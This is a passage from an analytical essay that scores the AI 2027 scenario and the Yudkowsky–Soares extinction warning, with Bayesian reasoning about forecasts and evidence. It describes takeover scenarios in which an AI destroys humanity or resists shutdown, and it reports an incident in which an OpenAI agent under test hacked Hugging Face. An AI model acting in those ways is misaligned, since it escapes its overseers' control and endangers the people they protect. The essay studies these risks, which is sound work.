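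The case for crediting the ozone warning with preventing a disaster is therefore much stronger than the case for crediting *Report 9*. A documented path leads from the 1974 research through scientific assessments to the treaty, so people evidently acted on the warning. There is also good evidence, much of it independent of the simulation, that inaction would have caused serious harm.

### Which steps would work for World3

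In all three fields, researchers asked whether the projections' conditions had held, tried to remove the effect of wrong assumptions, and, where outcomes allowed, compared the model with a simple alternative. People can apply parts of this method to World3 now.

The condition is the easiest part to check, and the data comparisons showed that the world has kept growing without deliberate limits. The scenarios' numerical assumptions can also be checked, such as how much pollution and resource use each unit of industrial output causes. Anyone comparing scenarios should make these checks before looking at which curve fits best.

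Correcting for the condition is harder with World3 than with the climate model Hansen's group used. The group supplied future greenhouse gas amounts to its model from outside, so others could later substitute the real ones. World3 calculates population, industry and pollution itself, and replacing those with real data would remove much of what the model is supposed to explain. A modeler can fairly replace the outside assumptions. One could take the 1972 equations, put in the measured changes in resource use and pollution per unit of output, leave every other parameter alone, and run the model for the years since. The equations are public, so this would take little more than good data.

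Unlike the refit by Nebel and colleagues, such a rerun could still fail to match the results, because nobody would adjust the parameters to fit them. The original stock of resources would still be unknown, so the modeler would have to run a range of values and report how much the answer depends on them.

A test of response per unit works for warming because the climate warms a little with every increase in forcing, so each decade provides some evidence. The same test would provide little evidence about World3's extraction costs until about half the resource is gone. The projected tropical ozone collapse would also show little sign beforehand, and scientists take it seriously only because they have seen the underlying reactions over Antarctica.

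World3 could get similar support from old oil provinces and mining districts, which have already passed the halfway point of depletion. Economists could measure whether the capital needed for each barrel or tonne rose there as steeply as in the model. If it rose much more slowly, the standard run would lose the mechanism behind its collapse, without anyone having to wait until the 2040s. A steep rise would support the model less strongly than a slow rise would count against it, because a depleted region can buy oil and copper from elsewhere and the whole world cannot.

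World3 can already be compared with simple forecasts, but the choice of forecast matters. A model of a growing economy would far too easily beat a forecast of no change. Trend extrapolation and a straight line are fairer tests, and World3 had mixed results against them in the earlier comparisons, which covered only the years of growth.

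## A dated AI scenario scored early: AI 2027

Anyone scoring *The Limits to Growth* must first argue about which dates it gave. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) leaves much less room for that argument. It follows artificial intelligence in short dated steps from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, with figures for test scores, computing power and company revenue. People began scoring it within six months. In early 2026 its authors thought the world was moving more slowly than their scenario, but by November they thought it was moving faster on one important measure.

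### The scenario and its two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 as the AI Futures Project. The scenario opens with impressive but unreliable AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A fictional company called OpenBrain then builds the world's biggest data centres and trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenBrain's models do more and more of the work of building their successors. In 2027 this feedback takes the company from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts) in about a year.

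The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues unchecked, and the superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending first, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

*AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it does not recommend either course, so it is closer to a prediction than the standard run was. It also calls this task impossible and its story one of many possible futures, and nobody should expect every detail of such a long story to come true. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the scenario's account of the goals its AIs develop. He said that any single claim that specific will be unlikely.

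Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a rougher scenario in which he got many things wrong but foresaw training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports.

### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title to mean that its authors expected superhuman AI by 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent this misunderstanding. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year (the mode) for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The invented forecast below shows how the mode and median can differ.

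| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 9% | 64% |
| Later or never | 36% | – |

This forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, but their median is 2029, and they give a 72 percent chance that 2027 will end without AGI. If it does end that way, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. Someone evenly split between this forecaster and a sceptic certain that AGI was decades away should lower their belief in the forecaster from 50 percent to 42 percent.

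The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's April 2025 median forecast for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Both are later than 2027, but the scenario's title invites readers to mistake that year for the median forecast.

### The reports that doom had been delayed

At the end of 2025 the group released a new forecasting model with later dates, and in January newspapers reported it as a reprieve. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories.

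The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the reports. Some implied that the group had been confident of a breakthrough in 2027. Some presented the default forecast on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, though it used Lifland's settings. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic in the new one. In the invented table, the last mistake alone would produce a two-year "delay", from 2027 to 2029, without the forecaster changing their mind.

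The new statistic was often the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which isn't necessarily the median date either. Suppose AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. The model gives 2030 when both inputs are set to their medians. But the chance that both breakthroughs have arrived by then is 25 percent, so the median date for AGI is later.

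The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median shifted by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. The group also conceded that the comparison was tricky because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

Unlike the postponed World3 peaks, these dates have moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Movement both ways is a sign that a forecaster is responding to evidence, though swings this large also suggest that no single date deserves much confidence. The forecast that had slipped was for the arrival of powerful AI. Reporting this as a delay to doom, like later claiming that doomers had been proved wrong, meant treating evidence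 about timing as evidence about danger.

### Measuring the pace

In February 2026 the group published its first full grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo used a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means progress is taking twice as long. They put the measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace overall and judged most of the descriptive ones to be on schedule.

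| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The bug-fixing score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. People who answered a separate forecasting survey also overestimated the score, expecting 88 percent by the end of 2025, when it reached 81. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's. Comparing a scenario with rival forecasts is a better test of its quality than the multiplier, because progress can be slower than the scenario depicts and still faster than nearly everyone else expected.

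METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the AI 2027 group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is a fairer test of the model, while the 0.66 figure is a fairer test of what the public was told.

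The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging over single predictions gave higher scores, with a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. For example, if four predictions about computing power were exactly on schedule and one about research speed were at 20 percent of the depicted pace, the mean over single predictions would be 84 percent and the median 100. The mean over categories would be 60 percent, because the research speed prediction would count for half. Neither method is wrong, but averaging by category stops a forecaster from raising the score by making many similar predictions.

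To turn a pace into a date, divide the time an event takes in the scenario by the multiplier:

expected date = April 2025 + months until the event in the scenario / pace multiplier

Full coding automation comes about 21 months into the scenario and superintelligence about 33.

| Pace multiplier | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
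| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The choice of average alone therefore moves the predicted date of superintelligence by a year and a half. The formula also holds the pace constant, which is doubtful in a scenario about accelerating progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this they predicted a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

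Uplift, the degree to which AI speeds up the work of AI companies' own staff, matters most to the story and did worst, at only 17 percent of the depicted pace. Most of the shortfall came from a revised starting point. The AI Futures Project explained that it had written the scenario before METR published a study suggesting that AI tools slowed programmers down. It now thought that uplift at the end of 2025 was about where it had originally placed it at the start of that year. Uplift had therefore grown, but from a lower base, which a single multiplier does not show well.

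### From 65 percent to 90 percent

By July the group had raised its estimate to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the range at roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of that rise may be an artefact of the grading, because the group had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these, the bug-fixing score, had been among the worst misses in February. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense when estimating the current pace, but they should be kept when judging the scenario as a whole.

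The August review reported several errors. In the scenario, the Chinese government recognizes AI's importance in mid-2026 and consolidates its companies' projects, but there was no sign of this. OpenBrain's security is good enough by then to protect it against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, whereas the real companies were not yet secure even against their own AI agents. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of AI's prominence in public opinion, though the group suspected that it had chosen a poor survey to measure this.

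Kokotajlo gained some confidence because three methods of estimating when coding would be fully automated gave nearly the same answer. But the group had chosen the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored its existing views.

### The November reversal

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team reviewed internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, the baseline period given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR tentatively guessed that AI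 itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, applied this to the scenario. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, or 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that speed-up about five months later. All of them now thought an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

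"Five months ahead" describes a single indicator, not a new average over revenue, valuations, benchmarks and public opinion. The August average had the world behind schedule. The indicator also depends on a very uncertain measurement. Lorica notes that METR's doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Applying the same 80 percent to 1.4 reduces AI's share from 1.7 times to 1.3. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

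Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result was also a severe failure for the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at under 4 percent. Either the model or the new measurement could be wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 60 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the model and started at 4 percent should then raise their estimate to only 20 percent, while someone who distrusted the model and started at 15 percent should raise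 theirs to 51 percent. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed their model, which is reasonable given its record, but this leaves them relying heavily on METR.

They did support the new forecast with several other methods, most of which pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but these methods are less independent than they look. One extends a trend in how much Anthropic's employees say AI speeds them up, another extends Anthropic's own graph of how many research tasks AI performs, and a third keeps only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate. If Anthropic's experience is unusual, or its staff exaggerate, several of the methods will be wrong for the same reason.

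### What the critics dispute

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that they concern the automation of AI research and provide no evidence about the next step, from superhuman research to superhuman ability at everything else. People who expect that step to take long usually think AI will lack data from other fields, and METR saw nothing inside Anthropic that bears on this.

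He also proposes another possible cause, faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training. By his calculation, if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Again on a multiplicative scale, that would explain about a third of METR's central estimate, a doubling, and nearly two thirds of its lower estimate, a 1.4-fold speed-up. His objection is therefore moderate if the central estimate is right and strong if the lower one is.

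His third criticism is of the employee surveys. In informal polls answered with emoji on Slack, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of headcount to keep the newest models instead of a much older one. He converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, but asking people what they would sacrifice is probably a better measure than an emoji poll.

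Others accepted more of the evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, though she works at METR and so is not an outside check on it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered the report strong evidence that AI research would soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

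### Grades from outside

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, which is a weakness. It wrote the predictions, chose how to measure them, and decided which to drop and which average to use. It also campaigns for a pause in AI development, so it has reasons to want both a good record and an urgent forecast. It published its grades in a spreadsheet and often marked itself harshly, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

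An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found in autumn 2025 that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, which it called "roughly one month behind". But only about five months of the scenario had elapsed by August, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 83 percent of the predicted pace. The check also called the early predictions substantially vindicated, which overlooks the large miss on the bug-fixing test.

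A more systematic outside tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In 2026 it classed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51 percent of all the predictions, 61 percent if the untestable ones are excluded, and 87 percent if the emerging ones are excluded as well. All three figures are accurate, so a percentage means little without its denominator. The tracker is not fully independent, because it calibrates some of its verdicts against the AI Futures Project's gradings.

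Most of AI 2027's capability predictions were running late, while several of its security predictions had come true early, a difference that an average would hide. In the scenario, an AI model becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before that.

A similar scorecard exists for *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". After two years, the scorecard listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade, but they were only months behind the best models. The scorecard lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict. Where the essay is ambiguous, the scorecard uses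 the meaning a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, which would also be a good rule for the disputes over *The Limits to Growth*.

Both scorecards keep a separate category for claims that are not yet due. The pace multiplier has no such category because it averages only what people can already measure, so a reader who hears that *AI 2027* is at 75 percent might easily think the figure covers the whole scenario.

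### Why no grade reaches the takeover

Every prediction graded so far comes from the part of the scenario that the race and slowdown endings share. Even if AI fixes bugs, earns revenue and speeds up research exactly on schedule, that is not evidence for one ending over the other. World3's scenarios were similarly hard to tell apart using data from the growth years.

Speed is still somewhat relevant to the danger. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, so if one arrives earlier, they will have less time to learn how. But that argument needs separate evidence about how hard the safety problem is, because benchmark scores and revenue figures don't measure that.

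January 2028 will be a real test of the capability forecasts. A forecaster in the middle of the group's range gives a 50 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before then, while a sceptic might give 5 percent. If it arrives, the odds that the forecaster is right rather than the sceptic should rise tenfold. If it does not, those odds should only roughly halve. The absence of such AI by the end of 2027 would therefore be modest evidence against the November forecast. It would be no evidence on whether a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, would take over, because none would exist yet.

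### A condition begins to shift

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group had been vague about this assumption until August, when it admitted that some of its members had assumed something different from what its documents implied. It then decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The original scenario was close to a prediction, but the later forecasts are projections that depend on a condition that may not hold.

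Within three weeks of the November forecast, Anthropic had begun to test that condition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) in September. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026), the delay runs from November to January and is mainly meant to improve security and alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its makers intend. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in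 new essay* (Lotz 2026).

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. These figures are rough, because they come from the group's own modelling, which had just badly mispredicted the speed of progress. One commenter also wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs.

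The estimates are still useful for later scoring because they limit how much of a missed forecast can be blamed on a slowdown. If no automated AI researcher has appeared by the end of 2028, a defender of the November forecast cannot blame measures estimated to have caused a delay of only a few weeks. If governments or companies paused development for a long time before then, the forecast would no longer apply. The group has not said how long a slowdown must be to count as "substantial", and it should do so before the outcome is known.

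## AI catastrophe warnings without a near date

Most warnings that AI could destroy humanity lack a timetable like that of *AI 2027*. The best known is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. A month before the book came out, a White House adviser declared such warnings wrong.

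### A condition and an outcome, but no date

The condition is that somebody builds an AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, using "anything remotely like current techniques" and current understanding. The predicted outcome is human extinction, which is much more severe than the collapse in World3.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could end up wanting something its makers never intended. Engineers adjust a modern AI's billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different sets of goals could produce the same scores. Similarly, evolution shaped people to like foods that kept them alive, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. An AI with unintended goals would, they argue, have a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. If it were capable enough, it would succeed, and nobody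 could learn from the mistake and try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the result easy to foresee and the timing hard, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. *The Limits to Growth* used a thrown ball to make the same point. But it also gave a deadline of a hundred years, while Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to a year for superhuman AI or to a maximum time between its arrival and the catastrophe.

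Some readers have supplied a date anyway. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, groups the book with *AI 2027* and writes that both expect superintelligence to destroy humanity or make it obsolete "within the next decade". Critics made the same mistake with the mineral tables of 1972. Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded less conditional, too. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem. The 2025 book makes the warning conditional again, since it calls for an international ban that would keep anyone from meeting the condition.

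### What could count against it now

The warning would clearly be wrong if someone built such an AI with present methods and people were still alive and in control many years later. Until then, critics can only test the steps of the argument, as economists did with World3.

The step about goals is the easiest to test. If ordinary training gave models the goals their makers intended, developers should be able to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and more capable models should need less correction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite, so evidence on these points could support or weaken their view. They also claim that safety methods that work on weak models will fail on a model strong enough to overpower its makers. This is much harder to test, because they can discount good behaviour today by arguing that a weak model has nothing to gain by rebelling.

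They can't discount it entirely, though, if they want bad behaviour to count in their favour. Yudkowsky has long stressed the relevant rule of probability himself:

P(warning) = P(incident) × P(warning | incident) + P(no incident) × P(warning | no incident)

Suppose someone thinks the warning has a 50 percent chance of being true and a serious incident has a 30 percent chance of happening. If an incident would raise their belief in the warning to 60 percent, the absence of one must lower it to about 46 percent.

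In at least one such incident, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and surprised OpenAI's staff. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The incident supports the first step of the argument because the agent did something its makers had not intended, but the support is limited because people who expect only ordinary engineering failures also expect some incidents like this. It has little bearing on whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone.

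The second half of the condition, which limits the warning to current techniques, is also unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares have not said how much a technique must change before the warning stops applying. Suppose researchers learn to read and set an AI's goals, and a superhuman AI built that way turns out to be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that the warning never applied because this was no longer a current technique. But every new model differs somewhat from the last, so without a stated threshold, they and their critics could disagree about whether a harmless superintelligence refuted the warning or fell outside it.

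### The verdicts of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. That weekend David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post with the economist Tyler Cowen's endorsement. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

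Sacks argued that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, the top models had similar scores, and companies kept overtaking one another. He also pointed out that models still needed heavy prompting and checking. He added that "this could change", which fits badly with his opening verdict. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted this qualification prominently.

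His evidence and that of other sceptics bears on three different claims.

| Claim | Sceptics' evidence in 2025 | Could anyone test it then? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon speed up its own development | No take-off (Sacks); no self-improving system (El Louadi) | Only forecasts already due | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate |
| One system will pull far ahead | Leading models score alike (Sacks) | Partly, but not for the period after AI automates research | Leading American companies remain within months of each other |
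| Superhuman AI will kill everyone | It hasn't happened (El Louadi) | No, because no such AI existed | Still no such AI |

The sceptics' evidence on speed has held up least well. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that there were "exactly zero instances" of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. For nearly all of those years, no computer could do AI research, so both believers and sceptics would have expected zero. METR's estimate for 2026 shows the acceleration that El Louadi had found no sign of, although it does not show a system improving itself without people.

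El Louadi's main graph could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. Its "observed" line plots predicted performance, which he calculated from the growth in computing power using a scaling law, a formula in which performance improves smoothly as computing power grows. The line would have missed any extra progress from AI doing research. A second graph shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold. But gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100 percent. Literacy, which was used to represent services in the World3 comparisons, also has a maximum of 100 percent and so has the same problem.

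The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a different case against short timelines. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he calls such timelines "widely off the mark" and reprints a list of weaknesses he drew up in summer 2025. Language models miscounted letters, broke the rules of chess and misjudged how likely they were to be right. He found the idea laughable that developers would fix all of this within three years. His verdict was also early, since that period runs until summer 2028.

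Some of Marcus's list already looks dated. He saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists except in menial work, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved tasks no public model had managed before, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success.

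Sacks had a stronger case about one system pulling ahead. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project might improve its AI so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to spread across many groups. Progress since then has looked more like what Hanson expected, which should lower confidence in Yudkowsky's account of how AI develops. It can't settle the debate, because Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AI does the research, and both views allow for close competition until then.

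Close competition is also less reassuring than Sacks suggested. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among "human/AI fusions". That expectation assumes that each AI serves its human partners, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. If they are right, any of five companies with similar models could make the condition come true.

### What the failed dates and false alarms cost

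Some people worried about AI have predicted dates that turned out wrong. In 2001 Yudkowsky's best guess was that his institute's own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was more hopeful about the result then, so this was not a failed forecast of catastrophe. But it was a bad miss by someone who now asks the world to trust his understanding of AI, and it is a good reason to ignore any date he offers. It is a weaker reason to reject his argument about goals, which he developed later and which does not depend on the date.

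When journalists interviewed twenty people in AI safety after the GPT-5 release, most said their timelines had lengthened slightly. Obsolete reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that AGI within even thirty years would justify a great deal of work now. Their reasoning is sound. But other people had used imminence to draw attention to their warnings, and it is reasonable for the public to notice when that part of the message changes. The publicity for *The Limits to Growth* created the same difficulty.

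Marcus thinks exaggerated urgency did damage because talk of nearly godlike AI gave companies free publicity, convinced governments that they had to have the technology, and drew attention away from cybercrime and misinformation. The exaggeration may also lead the public to ignore a warning when true AGI arrives. He still thinks society should work much harder on safety and that even ten or twenty years is not long. El Louadi adds that big companies can escape antitrust law by presenting themselves as the technology's only responsible guardians.

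These harms are plausible but hard to measure. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, boasted that it felt like "a PhD-level expert", so the companies would have had plenty of hype without warnings of catastrophe. El Louadi also objects that nobody can design rules for a superintelligence that does not exist. But if that were a reason to wait, nobody could prepare for a danger that must be handled correctly the first time.

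False alarms are also compatible with good judgment. Suppose a precaution costs c, lowers the chance of a catastrophe by d, and the catastrophe would cost L. The precaution is worth taking if

d × L > c

If a delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent, it is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as the delay. Even without the delay, no catastrophe would follow nine out of ten such warnings. A forecaster who put the risk at 10 percent has therefore not made an error if no catastrophe happens, and should not be judged like one who wrongly said it was certain by a given year.

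### Why current safety does not test the warning

By late 2026 evaluators had examined the danger from existing models in some detail. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or on training that made the models trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

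If AI models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, a year without one is almost certain whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right or wrong. Such years are therefore little evidence for or against their conditional warning.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Their reasoning matches that of METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which rated the risk from an older model, Claude Opus 4, as low partly because of the model's "limited capabilities".

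That reason for calm gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post adds that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, safe behaviour just before the change will be a poor guide to what follows, as with the tropical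 ozone in the simulated world without a treaty.

### What four quiet years are worth

Even a warning with a date and a probability is hard to test by waiting. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. Compare a forecaster who says exactly 10 percent per decade with one who says 1 percent. If the risk is the same every year, a forecaster who says p per decade gives n quiet years a probability of

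(1 − p)^(n/10)

The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 95.9 percent under the worried forecaster's view and 99.6 percent under the calm one's. Four such years therefore favour the calm forecaster by a ratio of 0.996/0.959, or about 1.04. Someone who began evenly divided between the two would then be 49 percent confident in the worried one. The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts.

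| Risk per decade | Chance of four quiet years | Ratio in favour of the 1% forecaster | Belief in the higher forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.9% | 1.04 | 49% |
| 25% | 89.1% | 1.12 | 47% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 1.31 | 43% |
| 99% | 15.8% | 6.3 | 14% |

Years without a disaster count heavily only against the near-certain forecast. It would take about 240 such years to favor the 1 percent forecast over the 10 percent forecast by a factor of ten. One piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the worried view is right would outweigh 145 of those years. Studying how AI systems behave is therefore a far quicker way to settle the disagreement than waiting to see whether a disaster happens.

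The ratio of 1.04 probably overstates the evidence for the calm forecaster, because few people think the risk is spread evenly over time. They expect most of it to come after AI surpasses people. If both forecasters put nine tenths of their risk after the first four years, the ratio falls to about 1.01.

Published probabilities are also hard to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" that range from about 10 to 20 percent, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.99 percent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, and many give no date. Two forecasters could give the same number even if one means loss of control by 2100 and the other means extinction by 2036.

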